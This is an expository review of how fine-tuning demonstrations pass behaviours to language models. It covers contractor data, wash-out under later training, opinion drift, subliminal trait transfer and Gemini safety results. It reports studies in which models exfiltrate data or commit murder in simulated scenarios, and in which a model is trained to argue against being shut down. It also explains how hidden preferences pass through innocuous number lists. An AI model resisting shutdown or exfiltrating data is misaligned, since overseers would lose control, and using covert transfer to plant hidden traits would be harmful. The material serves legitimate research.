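This differs from concerted transmission in a village. Suppose 30 of 40 contractors end their answers with a summary and the other 10 don't. If nothing in the prompt predicts which a contractor will do, the fine-tuning loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these proportions, so the model would learn to write a summary 75% of the time. A person who learned from the same 40 people would probably settle on one habit.

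Companies often run models at a setting, called the temperature, that makes likely choices even more likely. At temperature $T$, an option with probability $p$ out of two is chosen with probability

$$p_T = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}.$$

At a sampling temperature of $T = 0.5$, a habit with a probability of 75% appears 90% of the time. A habit that only one contractor in forty had would have a probability of 2.5% and appear in fewer than one answer in a thousand. The effect resembles conformity, although it happens when the model writes rather than when it learns. These figures assume that the model learns general proportions, but Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT was already overfitting the demonstrations after one pass through them.

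A contractor who starts doing something new has little influence, as in a village where everyone teaches the same thing. But if the developer adds the new habit to the instructions and 90% of the demonstrations follow them, the next model could learn it almost at once. Instructions can make demonstrations uniform without making them slow to change, because a developer can edit a document, while a village would have to persuade most of its elders.

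How much the contractors agreed is harder to establish. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with each other about the quality of answers 72.6% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers but far from unanimous. Contractors from a separate group, who hadn't taken the screening test and wrote none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening therefore doesn't seem to explain the agreement, which may come from shared ideas about what makes a good answer. The researchers also divided the contractors into five groups and trained models to predict preferences using four groups at a time. The models were 72.4% accurate for contractors in the groups they had learned from and 69.6% accurate for those in the remaining group, so most of the predictable preferences were common to all the groups.

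All these results are about judging answers. Two contractors could agree on which of two answers was better and still write very different ones themselves.

Even if contractors agreed perfectly, writing demonstrations would lack an important part of concerted transmission, the group's reaction when the learner gets something wrong, as when Hadza children are mocked for not sharing. Contractors respond to the model's own behaviour only when they rank its answers. Fine-tuning is one-sided, which makes it closer to what the anthropologist William Durham called imposition, where a group uses force to transmit its culture. Hewlett and colleagues treat imposition as a type of concerted transmission and give the example of governments that make hunter-gatherers settle in one place. But people can resist a government, or comply in public and keep their customs at home.

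### Teaching something you don't do

In the equations of cultural transmission, people pass on the traits they have, but contractors can demonstrate traits they lack. For example, a contractor who likes blunt answers may write tactful ones because the instructions call for tact.

Suppose a share $h$ of contractors would write tactfully if left to themselves, and the instructions ask everyone to be tactful. If contractors follow the instructions in a share $c$ of their answers and otherwise write as they like, the share of tactful demonstrations is

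$$c + (1-c)h.$$

With $c = 0.9$, a team produces 91% tactful answers if 10% of its members are naturally tactful, and 99% if 90% are. The instructions reduce a difference of 80 percentage points between the teams to a difference of 8 between their demonstrations.

OpenAI's changing priorities fit this picture, because it expected contractors to follow those priorities regardless of their own preferences. But instructions can't cover everything. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that annotators' feedback inevitably reflects their own perspectives on how to use language, even after careful selection and instruction. A contractor told to be polite still decides how long her sentences are and whether to say "perhaps" or "maybe".

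One demonstration can therefore carry traits from two sources. The tact comes from the developer, since it would appear no matter who wrote the answer, while the "perhaps" comes from the contractor. The same distinction applies to demonstrations written by models. To train Qwen3.5-4B to argue against being shut down, de la Fuente and Conmy had GPT-4.1 write the answers from a description of that behaviour. The answers are evidence that GPT-4.1 could follow the description, but not that it would argue the same way without that description. If a model instead answers ordinary questions in its usual manner and another model trains on the answers, the traits passed on are more plausibly the first model's own.

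### Copying an earlier model's weights

Supervised fine-tuning starts from existing weights. InstructGPT began as a copy of GPT-3, so it already had everything GPT-3 had learned when it was trained on its first demonstration. Copying weights is closer to genetic inheritance than any demonstration is, because it passes on the whole model, including habits that nobody has noticed or would choose to teach. In some ways a copied model inherits more than a child does, since a child gets half of each parent's genes and none of their learning.

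How often this happens depends on which models we count. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes developers as training each new AI from scratch, without reusing the computation used for earlier ones. That describes large new base models. But Gilestro reports that most of the three million models on Hugging Face, a public repository, descend from a few foundation models through further training, copying of outputs or merging.

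Merging averages the weights of two or more models, so the merged model has something like biological parents. It can perform worse than any of them if they have learned conflicting habits. Gilestro trained pairs of models on opposite conventions for ambiguous requests, such as sorting a list when the direction isn't specified. On those requests, the merged models scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 in three runs, while the parents scored between 0.23 and 0.25. A child whose parents bake differently can pick one method, but a merged model may follow neither convention properly.

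An assistant thus gets traits from both its base model and its demonstrators, much as people get them from their genes and their upbringing. The surveys of students and their parents couldn't separate those two influences. Developers can do so more easily by giving the same demonstrations to different base models, or different demonstrations to copies of the same one. The second method is like studying identical twins who went to different schools, except that developers can train as many copies as their budget allows.

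### What each reading predicts

The readings lead to different expectations about how habits change across the population of assistants.

| If demonstrations work like | Expected change across models | Expected differences | What would bring about a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons from parents | Slow | Large between developers | Failed copying, or a small bias over many generations |
| Lessons from one teacher with many learners | Fast | Small among models with the same teacher | New instructions, or a new model to copy |
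| Lessons from many teachers who agree | Slow | Small within a developer, large between developers | Most of the demonstrators changing their minds |
| Lessons from peers | Fast | Shrinking as models learn from each other | Contact with other models' output |

When contractors follow shared instructions, the one-teacher row should apply to anything the instructions mention. The developer is the teacher, and the learners include every model it trains under those instructions. Habits that the instructions don't mention should behave more like lessons from many teachers. They would change little when one contractor leaves but could shift if the developer replaced the whole team, whether with new contractors or a single model.

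A developer could check this by training copies of one base model on four sets of demonstrations, with two teams of contractors each writing one set under the old instructions and one under the new. If the reading is right, habits covered by the instructions should depend mainly on which instructions were used, and other habits mainly on which team wrote the demonstrations. The difference between teams would also show how much is lost by treating contractors as interchangeable.

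These predictions are about population turnover. Editing the developer's instructions changes only later training, so it doesn't affect how long a model keeps a habit it has already learned. Retention depends more on the fact that demonstrations come after pretraining and usually before reinforcement learning. If what a learner acquires first is hardest to replace, habits from pretraining should outlast those from demonstrations, whether a person or a model wrote the demonstrations. The same rule would favor demonstrations over later reinforcement learning, but only if models share the human tendency to hold on to what they learned earlier. Fine-tuning makes larger updates on tokens the model didn't expect, which is a reason to doubt that models do.

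## Do behaviours learned from demonstrations survive later training?

A language model's training rarely ends with demonstrations. Reinforcement learning usually follows, and when a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train it further.

Researchers have tested several times whether learned behaviours survive later training, and the results seem to disagree. In one test, training on harmless, unrelated examples removed most of what a model had learned from demonstrations. In others, behaviours learned through fine-tuning changed little during later training. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the later training contained.

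### Learning a philosophy and losing it

De la Fuente and Conmy compared two versions of Qwen3-32B, one that learned the philosophy of impermanence from Claude Opus's demonstrations alone and one that trained on synthetic documents first. The researchers who made the second version call this extra stage model spec midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning.

The philosophy is supposed to make a model less self-interested. De la Fuente and Conmy measured this with simulated scenarios in which a model can commit murder or move data out of a system without permission (exfiltration). The original Qwen3-32B took the harmful action in roughly 40% to 46% of trials.

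They then continued training both versions on the same generic requests, with answers that Qwen3-32B had written itself. None of these examples concerned impermanence. At regular intervals they repeated the scenarios and also gave the models GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, to check their general ability. If $m_0$ is the rate of harmful behaviour at the start of this later training, $m_t$ the rate at a later checkpoint and $m_{\text{orig}}$ the rate in the original Qwen3-32B, the share of the effect that has washed out is

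$$\frac{m_t - m_0}{m_{\text{orig}} - m_0}.$$

Suppose the original model misbehaves in 40% of trials and the philosophy reduces this to 10%. If the rate rises to 25% after later training, half of the effect is gone.

At its worst point, the version trained only on demonstrations had lost 88% of the effect, while the version trained on documents first had lost 39%. In the example, these losses would bring misbehaviour back up to about 36% and 22%, respectively.

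De la Fuente and Conmy trained each version only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs. Their measurements can also drift between sessions. In another comparison, a gap of 8.3 percentage points between two models shrank to 0.2 when they tested both in the same session. The gap between 88% and 39% is much larger, and they call it strong evidence of the direction of the effect but not a precise estimate.

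It is harder to say why the documents helped. The second version had more training on the philosophy, received some of it earlier, and received it in a different form. Any of these differences could explain the improvement.

The later "unrelated" examples may also have trained the model to answer as it did before it learned the philosophy. They were Qwen3-32B's own answers, and in a related experiment such answers came from the model before it had learned the philosophy. The same may be true here. Learning the philosophy had lowered the first version's GPQA score from about 70% to 46%, and training on these answers raised the scores again as the philosophy faded.

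### The same examples, mixed in or added later

De la Fuente and Conmy also varied when the unrelated examples appeared. They used 9,963 demonstrations of the philosophy and 2,956 generic requests that Qwen3-32B had answered itself. They either shuffled the two sets together from the start or added the generic examples only after the model had learned the philosophy.

| Training | Harmful behaviour | GPQA score |
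|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-32B | About 40–46% | 70% |
| Philosophy demonstrations only | About 2–3% | 48% |
| Both sets shuffled together | 4% | 69% |
| Philosophy first, generic examples afterwards | 41% | 71% |

Both recipes restored the model's general ability, but only the shuffled one kept the philosophy. When the generic examples came last, harmful behaviour returned to its original level. The last row comes from a separate, earlier run, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain, but a gap of 37 percentage points is hard to explain without the order of the examples.

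When the sets are shuffled, the model sees demonstrations of the philosophy until training ends, so later demonstrations can restore whatever the generic examples undo. This can't happen when the generic examples come last. In this experiment, the most recent training had more influence than earlier training, whereas humans tend to retain what they learned first.

Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The philosophy faded faster when later training kept adjusting the additional weights that held it than when the developer merged those weights into the model and started a new set. How well the philosophy survived also depended on the kind of generic request mixed in while the model was learning it. Most of these comparisons rest on single runs.

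### Opinions that outlast preference training

Fine-tuning can also leave lasting effects that nobody intended. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the opinions of four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training. At many points during training, the researchers asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and collected five answers to each. GPT-4o classified every answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these labels by hand and agreed with 92%.

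Researchers fine-tuned models on either WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic examples of following instructions. After training on WildChat, one Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, and it was close to its peak after 9% of the training. After training on Alpaca, the same model's probability of giving a supportive answer rose by 15 points, while its probability of giving a neutral one hardly rose.

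The datasets leaned the same way. Among the WildChat examples relevant to the 11 topics, 72.3% were neutral, while 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. Nobody built either dataset to teach views on immigration, but the models learned such views from them.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on two public sets of paired answers, in which one answer of each pair is marked as better. They concluded that this changed the models' opinions very little, but their figures are less uniform. Across three topics and three training algorithms, the probability of a supportive answer changed by 11 points or less in six of the nine combinations. The exceptions included climate change, where support rose by 27 points under SimPO and 20 under PPO. These shifts are larger than the one Alpaca produced on immigration, though smaller than the one WildChat produced.

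Where opinions persisted, the preference data may never have favoured different ones. Bhatia and colleagues found that the better and worse answers in a pair usually took the same position and differed in things like length and tone, so the training was a weak test of retention.

Researchers had a model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They then trained some models to prefer the supporting answers and others to prefer the opposing ones. The outcome depended on the training algorithm. PPO barely changed support for immigration, with shifts of 0 and −2 points in the two cases. SimPO raised it by 15 points in models trained to prefer the supporting answers. DPO strongly amplified a position the model already leaned towards, but moved the model only part of the way towards a position it rarely took.

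PPO's result has a simple explanation. Its loss includes a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, as InstructGPT's training did. Write $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ for the fine-tuned model's probabilities, $\pi$ for the new ones, $r$ for the reward and $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty. The loss is then

$$-\mathbb{E}[r(y)] + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The probabilities that make this loss smallest are

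$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the demonstrations left a model with a 30% chance of supporting a proposal, and supporting it earns one more point of reward than not supporting it. With $\beta = 1$ the chance rises to 54%, but with $\beta = 5$ it rises only to 34%. If the demonstrations had left the model with a 1% chance, $\beta = 1$ would raise it to just 2.7%. The new probability is the old one multiplied by a factor, so an answer that the demonstrations made rare tends to stay rare.

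Bhatia and colleagues confirmed that a smaller penalty allowed larger changes in opinion. How much survives is therefore partly the developer's choice, through $\beta$.

### Gemini with and without its later training

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, published in June 2026, reports a similar comparison on Google's commercial models. Researchers fine-tuned pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on the usual Gemini data, but left out reinforcement learning and the other later stages. They then compared these models with the public versions.

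The tests covered ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmless requests, unsafe answers to harmful ones, and cheating on a programming task. The researchers also ran the fine-tuned and public models on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. The two kinds of model behaved much alike on all of these tests. This surprised the researchers, who warn that the result may not hold for other companies' models or for later versions of Gemini.

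The result fits the idea that behaviour learned from demonstrations survives reinforcement learning, but it doesn't prove it. The later training may not have pushed against these behaviours, just as ordinary preference data didn't push against opinions about immigration. Some of the behaviours may also come from pretraining, in which case the model learned less from the demonstrations. Google DeepMind credits the combination of pretraining and fine-tuning without separating their effects.

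### Trying to change a model's decisions

Companies that build products on someone else's model often want it to behave differently. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) tested how often such changes succeed. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct moderate medical claims and social media posts, deciding whether to remove or allow each one. First they gave no policy, to see what each model did by default. Then they put a stricter or a more permissive policy in the prompt. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on up to 1,500 decisions that followed the new policy.

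The override success rate is the share of default decisions that changed, and the rest counted as "inertia". By this measure, the models' defaults were very resistant to change. When Llama was given a stricter policy on medical claims, it changed only 10.2% of its decisions to allow a claim. On social media posts, fine-tuning Llama towards the stricter policy changed 21.3% of its decisions to allow a post, while putting the policy in its prompt without fine-tuning changed 48.0%. For Mistral, fine-tuning changed 11.6% and prompting changed 58.1%.

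However, this measure counts every post the model allowed by default as one the stricter policy should remove. The policy covers slurs, derogatory language and offensive content, so it would presumably allow harmless posts. Llama allowed 127 of the 500 posts by default. The rates that Barreto and colleagues report for each type of post fit only one plausible breakdown, shown here.

| Type of post | Allowed by default | Removed after fine-tuning |
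|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 4 | 3 |
| Offensive | 24 | 19 |
| Neither | 99 | 5 |

After fine-tuning, Llama removed 22 of the 28 hateful or offensive posts and left up 94 of the 99 harmless ones, so it mostly followed the policy. With the policy only in its prompt, it had removed 61 posts, at least 33 of them harmless. The model's apparent stubbornness after fine-tuning may therefore be improved accuracy.

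Only six of the 127 decisions clearly showed resistance to the new policy. The medical results may have the same problem, since a stricter policy that still permits well-supported claims shouldn't change the decision to allow one. The study also wasn't designed to show which earlier training produced the defaults. Both models had already been through pretraining and fine-tuning, and Barreto and colleagues say that inertia alone can't identify the source.

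### Why pretraining might win

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that when a model loses behaviours it learned from demonstrations, it returns to what it learned in pretraining. They compare this to a spring going back to its natural length.

Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits, so training on several datasets is like compressing all of them with one limited tool. Ji and colleagues then ask what happens when someone adds a small amount of new data. They conclude that the model's fit to each older dataset gets worse by an amount inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If $|D_i|$ is the size of a dataset and $\Delta_i$ is how far the model moves away from it, then

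$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2.$$

When two springs are joined end to end, the same force stretches the weaker one further. Similarly, if the pretraining text is 10,000 times larger than the set of demonstrations, the same disturbance moves the model about 10,000 times further from the demonstrations than from the pretraining text.

The derivation relies on an assumption about how the text is distributed, and it treats the model as if it had learned from all the datasets together, so it leaves out the order of training. According to this theory, the effects of pretraining last because there is so much pretraining data, and they would last just as well if pretraining came second.

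In the first of two tests, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models and saved a copy after each third of the training. They then trained later copies on answers written by earlier copies, and earlier copies on answers written by later ones. The training loss was lower for the later copies learning from earlier answers in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different answers, so the loss may have been lower because earlier copies write text that is easier to predict.

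The second test resembles the later training that people worry about most. The researchers fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models that had seen more good examples started out better but got worse faster and ended up worse than the others. After the initial drop, the decline slowed.

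More demonstrations gave less protection, which is surprising because the spring equation seems to predict that a larger set of demonstrations should act like a stiffer spring. Ji and colleagues explain the fast drop by saying that a heavily trained model is further from its pretrained state and so gets pulled back harder. But this doesn't explain why it should end up worse than a model with less training. The later slowdown is also weak evidence of spring-like behaviour, since a model that already behaves badly has less room to get worse.

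They also found that the initial drop was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining, as they expected if pretraining pulls a model back. However, these models may simply learn faster from any examples, including bad ones.

### Does the mode of transmission explain any of this?

Claude wrote the demonstrations for both versions of Qwen3-32B in the wash-out experiment, so a difference in demonstrators can't explain why one lost 88% of the philosophy and the other 39%. In the experiment that shuffled the examples, both recipes used the same examples, written by Claude and Qwen3-32B, but the philosophy survived in only one. We can't tell from either result whether a parent-like demonstrator would teach more durable lessons than a peer-like one, but retention can change a great deal even when the demonstrators stay the same.

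The order of training partly explains whether the philosophy survives. Generic examples erased it when they came last, but training on documents before the demonstrations seems to have made it more durable. Both results make sense if recent training largely determines how a model behaves now, while earlier training determines the behaviour it reverts to when the effects of recent training fade. Training first on documents about the philosophy may therefore give the model some of it to revert to, which demonstrations alone would not.

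Quantity also matters, but the evidence is mixed. Ji and colleagues argue that what a model learns in pretraining lasts because pretraining is so much larger than fine-tuning. Yet they found that fine-tuning on more examples of good behaviour didn't make the behaviour last. The amount of training on a behaviour may matter less than how much of what else the model has learned fits with it. This would be similar to Jansson's account of people, in which a belief that fits with many others is hard to replace.

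Varied training material could help for a similar reason. A model that learns a philosophy only from examples of answered requests may treat it as a way of answering requests. Later training examples are also answers to requests, so they compete with it directly. Documents can describe the same ideas in other settings. Developers can also spread specialised text thinly through pretraining rather than saving it all for fine-tuning. The model then needs less adjustment later and tends to lose less of its general knowledge, but this doesn't show that a newly learned habit would also be better protected.

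Among people, all of these explanations would favour parents, but for a language model they favour the pretraining text.

### An experiment that would separate them

No study described here compares how long a behaviour lasts after different demonstrators teach it in the same way. The closest is Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, in which researchers fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts with answers from different models. Some traits depended on which model had written the answers, but the researchers didn't train the model further to see which traits lasted.

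A developer could extend this by teaching one habit, such as mentioning a drawback of anything the model recommends. Four demonstrators would each write a set of examples: a team of contractors, the learner's predecessor, an unrelated model and the learner itself. To keep the content the same, the developer would give them an outline of each answer, including the recommendation and its drawback, and ask only for the wording. The sets would have the same number of examples and be similar in length.

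The developer would train copies of one base model on each set of demonstrations, at the same point in training, and measure how often each copy mentioned a drawback. Half of the copies would then train on a shared set of unrelated examples, to test whether the habit fades. The other half would train on a shared set of examples that recommend things without mentioning drawbacks, to test how well the habit survives training that contradicts it. The developer would measure all the copies again at regular intervals.

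The unrelated examples should come from people who wrote none of the demonstrations. If the learner wrote them, they might protect the habit in copies that had also learned it from the learner's own answers. The experiment would then measure the effect of the similarity between the examples and those answers instead of retention.

Some demonstrators will probably teach the habit more strongly than others, even with identical outlines. De la Fuente and Conmy found such a difference when GPT-4.1 and the learner rewrote the same answers. A habit that starts at 95% and falls to 60% is hard to compare with one that starts at 70% and falls to 50%. The developer would therefore need to train some copies on fewer examples, so that copies with different demonstrators start from about the same level.

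To see whether order matters more than the demonstrator, the developer would repeat the experiment with the demonstrations placed before the model's general training in following instructions. That makes eight groups of copies, one for each combination of four demonstrators and two points in training.

One copy per group wouldn't be enough. Suppose copies with identical training differ in how much of the habit they lose, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With three copies per group, the difference between two groups has a standard error of about

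$$15 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}} \approx 12$$

points, so only a gap of about 25 points or more would stand out. This would be enough to confirm a gap as large as the one between 88% and 39%, but it could easily miss a smaller effect of the demonstrator. Ten copies per group would bring the detectable gap down to about 13 points.

If behaviours learned from the predecessor lasted longer than those learned from the unrelated model at both points in training, that would be the first good evidence that something like parental transmission makes a model's habits more durable. If behaviours lasted about equally well regardless of the demonstrator, and all lasted longer when learned earlier, timing would be the better explanation.

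## Does it matter whether the demonstrator is related to the learner?

A model's predecessor is an elder. If it started from the same weights as the learner, it is also something like a blood relative, so it resembles a human parent in both respects. Kinship has no effect of its own in the equations of cultural transmission, but starting from the same weights sometimes matters for language models, most clearly when the learner picks up something that no reader can find in the demonstrations.

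### Learning a preference from lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can acquire another model's preference from text unrelated to that preference, which they called subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) followed the same procedure in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They gave one model, the teacher, a standing instruction such as "You love cats," asked it to write sequences of numbers, and discarded any answer that referred to the preference. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction. When asked 50 questions like "What is your favorite animal?", the student named the teacher's animal more often than it had before fine-tuning.

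The effect can survive strict filtering. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, kept only lists of positive whole numbers below 1,000 with consistent separators. After training on 30,000 such lists, students based on Llama 3.1 8B named the teacher's animal almost every time. But the effect varies a great deal. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals on a Qwen model, and some, including raccoons and frogs, didn't transfer at all.

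Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that started from independently chosen random weights, so a student seemed to need a teacher that started from the same weights.

### Why shared starting weights could matter

Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason for this, which is easiest to see in a simplified form. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and learning to like cats changes the teacher's weights by a small amount $d$. Its answers to requests for numbers then change by about $Jd$, where $J$ records how much each output changes when each weight changes. If we train the student to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, the first step changes its weights by $\eta J^\top J d$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Multiplying this by the teacher's own change gives

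$$d \cdot \left(\eta J^\top J d\right) = \eta\,\|Jd\|^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's first step never goes against the teacher's change, even though the training contains only numbers.

For example, suppose a teacher and student start as copies of a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, which calculates a number score as $a + 2b$ and a cat score as $3b$. Training the teacher to like cats raises its $b$ by 0.1, so its cat score rises by 0.3 and its number score by 0.2. We then train the student to match only the teacher's number score. A change in either weight could explain the higher score, so training raises both in proportion to their effect on it, $a$ by 0.04 and $b$ by 0.08. The student's cat score therefore rises by 0.24, four-fifths of the teacher's gain.

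An unrelated model might calculate its number score as $a - 2b$. Matching the same rise of 0.2 would then raise $a$ by 0.04 and lower $b$ by 0.08. Its cat score would fall by 0.24 instead of rising, because the model is wired differently.

This argument applies to a teacher whose weights have changed slightly. A teacher that has only received an instruction has the same weights as the student, so something else must connect the instruction to the numbers.

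### How a preference gets into the numbers

Blank and colleagues think the connection is a steering vector. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations, and a steering vector is a fixed list added to them to push the model's behaviour in some direction. The researchers measured how the instruction "You love cats." shifted the teacher's activations on average. When they removed this shift but kept the instruction, the numbers the teacher generated no longer passed on the preference. When they added the shift to a model without the instruction, the numbers it generated did pass it on.

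The student's activations also moved in nearly the same direction during training. Undoing that movement removed more than half of the preference. If this account is right, the student learns to behave as if it were constantly being steered towards cats.

It would also explain why models learn better from related models, since different models represent the same idea with different directions. Blank and colleagues found that steering a model towards a trait helped it predict its own trait-biased text, but steering OLMo-3-7B made it worse at predicting numbers generated by Qwen2.5-7B.

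Hadley and Gultepe asked what information the numbers contain. A teacher that likes cats might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. Any model that has read enough human writing could share that association, so the learner wouldn't need to be related to the teacher. Alternatively, the link between cats and certain numbers could be an accident of one model's weights, which would have little effect on a model with different weights.

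To test whether accidental associations matter, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should obscure meaningful associations but add to accidental ones. Across ten random seeds, the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama. They take this as strong evidence that accidental associations matter, though not as proof that nothing else does. The noise might also have made the students easier to change in general, which would strengthen the effect of any training. Giving the teacher and student different noise would test more directly whether their relatedness matters.

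The link between a teacher's preference and the numbers it generates can't be completely arbitrary, however. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise its student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than "emerald". Transfer was stronger between similar traits than between dissimilar ones in all 30 of their settings. Colours that changed the teacher's choice of numbers in similar ways also tended to have similar effects on students. This fits poorly with Hadley and Gultepe's suggestion that the link is almost random. But the teachers and students in these experiments always shared a base model, so the results don't show whether an unrelated student could learn from the same patterns.

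The two accounts also differ on whether students of instructed teachers learn a steering vector. Hadley and Gultepe found no sign of one, though they did find one when they steered the teacher directly. They looked for a vector obtained by asking the model to talk about the animal, whereas Blank and colleagues used the shift that the instruction caused. That may explain part of the disagreement, but not why Hadley and Gultepe also failed when they tried to train a steering vector on the instructed teacher's numbers. The two teams also used different models.

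### Transfer between unrelated models

Tang and Anand weakened the case for shared weights in October 2026. They worked mainly with versions of Pythia-160M, a small open model. Some versions had the same starting weights but were trained on the pretraining text in a different order, while others differed in both starting weights and order. They also used OLMo models with a billion weights, some of which had been trained on different collections of text.

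They fine-tuned each teacher to prefer an animal, had it write lists of numbers and trained students on 10,000 of those lists. Control students learned from numbers written by a teacher without the preference. The table shows how many students had a higher probability of naming the animal than every control for the same pair of models, and how much those students typically gained over their matched controls.

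| What the teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: the same finished model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia: starting weights, but not the order of the text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia: the order of the text, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo: the same finished model | 86% | 9.6 points |
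| OLMo: starting weights, but not the collection of text | 37% | 2.1 points |
| OLMo: the collection of text, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row contains far more successes than chance would produce, so none of these kinds of kinship is necessary. But the last column excludes students that didn't beat the controls, which makes the weaker rows look better than they are. Averaged over all the runs with dogs, the gain was about 45 percentage points larger when the Pythia teacher and student were the same model than when they shared neither starting weights nor the order of the text. Some of the strongest results between different Pythia models came only after long training, which made the students worse at predicting ordinary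 text.

Shared starting weights clearly helped in Pythia but made no detectable difference in OLMo, so the table doesn't support a simple rule about descent. In both families, it helped most when the teacher and student were the same finished model.

Two models can differ even if they start from the same weights and train on the same text in the same order. Tang and Anand retrained Pythia-160M this way, but on eight processors instead of 32. Small numerical differences can build up over a long training run, and transfer between the copy and the original was only about as strong as between versions that had read the text in different orders. Tang and Anand also found that three published versions that were supposed to have different starting weights had the original's, so they had to train new ones.

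A teacher built on the student's own weights is not always effective. Early in pretraining, numbers generated by such a teacher transferred little of its preference, even when it had learned that preference almost perfectly. Transfer rose sharply later in pretraining. The abilities to pass on a preference and to pick one up also developed separately. Teachers built from Pythia-160M at step 85,000 of its training had more effect on later versions of the model than on the version from that same step.

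The signal can be simpler than the earlier accounts suggest. For each teacher, Tang and Anand counted how often each number came first in its lists, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, so their order had no meaning. In Pythia, these lists kept 40–92% of the transfer between copies of the same model. In OLMo they kept only 5–36%, and earlier studies of larger assistants had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. An unrelated model may pick up a preference for certain numbers more easily than a pattern in their order, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

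Tang and Anand also found transfer without a training algorithm that Blank and colleagues had thought necessary. They found it too when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small added set. Both sets of results come from narrow tests of preferences, and the most detailed comparisons between unrelated models used very small models.

### When the teacher grades the learner's own text

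Relatedness mattered less in on-policy distillation, where Tang and Anand found no consistent advantage for teachers built from the student's own base model. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of the 30 pairs they tried, and in 13 of the 30 the student learned more from the unrelated teacher than from one that shared its base model.

The main reason is probably that this method gives the student much more information than a list of numbers does. Even if the text never mentions bears, the teacher can give "bear" a higher probability than the student does at thousands of points in it. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, Tang and Anand removed 43 animal names from the comparison, and transfer fell sharply. Some remained between copies of the same model, but almost none when Pythia-160M taught the larger Pythia-410M.

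In that pair, most of what the student learned was therefore the teacher's preferences among the animal words themselves. The models don't need similar weights for this, but they do have to divide text into the same tokens. When the vocabularies only partly matched, Tang and Anand compared only the shared tokens. Direction also mattered. Pythia-160M passed the preference to every larger Pythia model they tested, up to 2.8 billion weights, but learned little from any of them.

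### Demonstrations in the learner's own style

Most developers want to teach a visible habit without harming what the model can already do, rather than pass on a secret preference. Here too, it matters how close the demonstrator is to the learner.

De la Fuente and Conmy had GPT-4.1 write answers, which either GPT-4.1 or the learner, Qwen3.5-4B, then rewrote. They compared how strongly the learner picked up the habit and how well it scored on GPQA, the set of difficult science questions. GPT-4.1's rewrites taught concern for animals and resistance to being shut down more strongly, but the learner's own rewrites did less damage to its score. They then repeated the test with two more rewriters, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from the learner's family.

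| Who rewrote the answers | GPQA after learning concern for animals | GPQA after learning to resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| The learner, Qwen3.5-4B | 67.2% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 67.5% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4.1 or Sonnet 5 | 57–60% | 57–60% |
| Nobody (no fine-tuning) | 73–74% | 73–74% |

Text rewritten by the larger Qwen model did no more damage than text rewritten by the learner itself. It also taught concern for animals less strongly than GPT-4.1's text did, with a score of 1.65 against 2.03 on a scale from 0 to 5. The two Qwen models can't have the same starting weights, because they are different sizes. They do write similarly, and the damage was greater when the learner assigned the rewritten text a lower probability. De la Fuente and Conmy caution that the identity of the rewriter and its distance from the learner changed together, so they can't completely separate the effects of the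 two.

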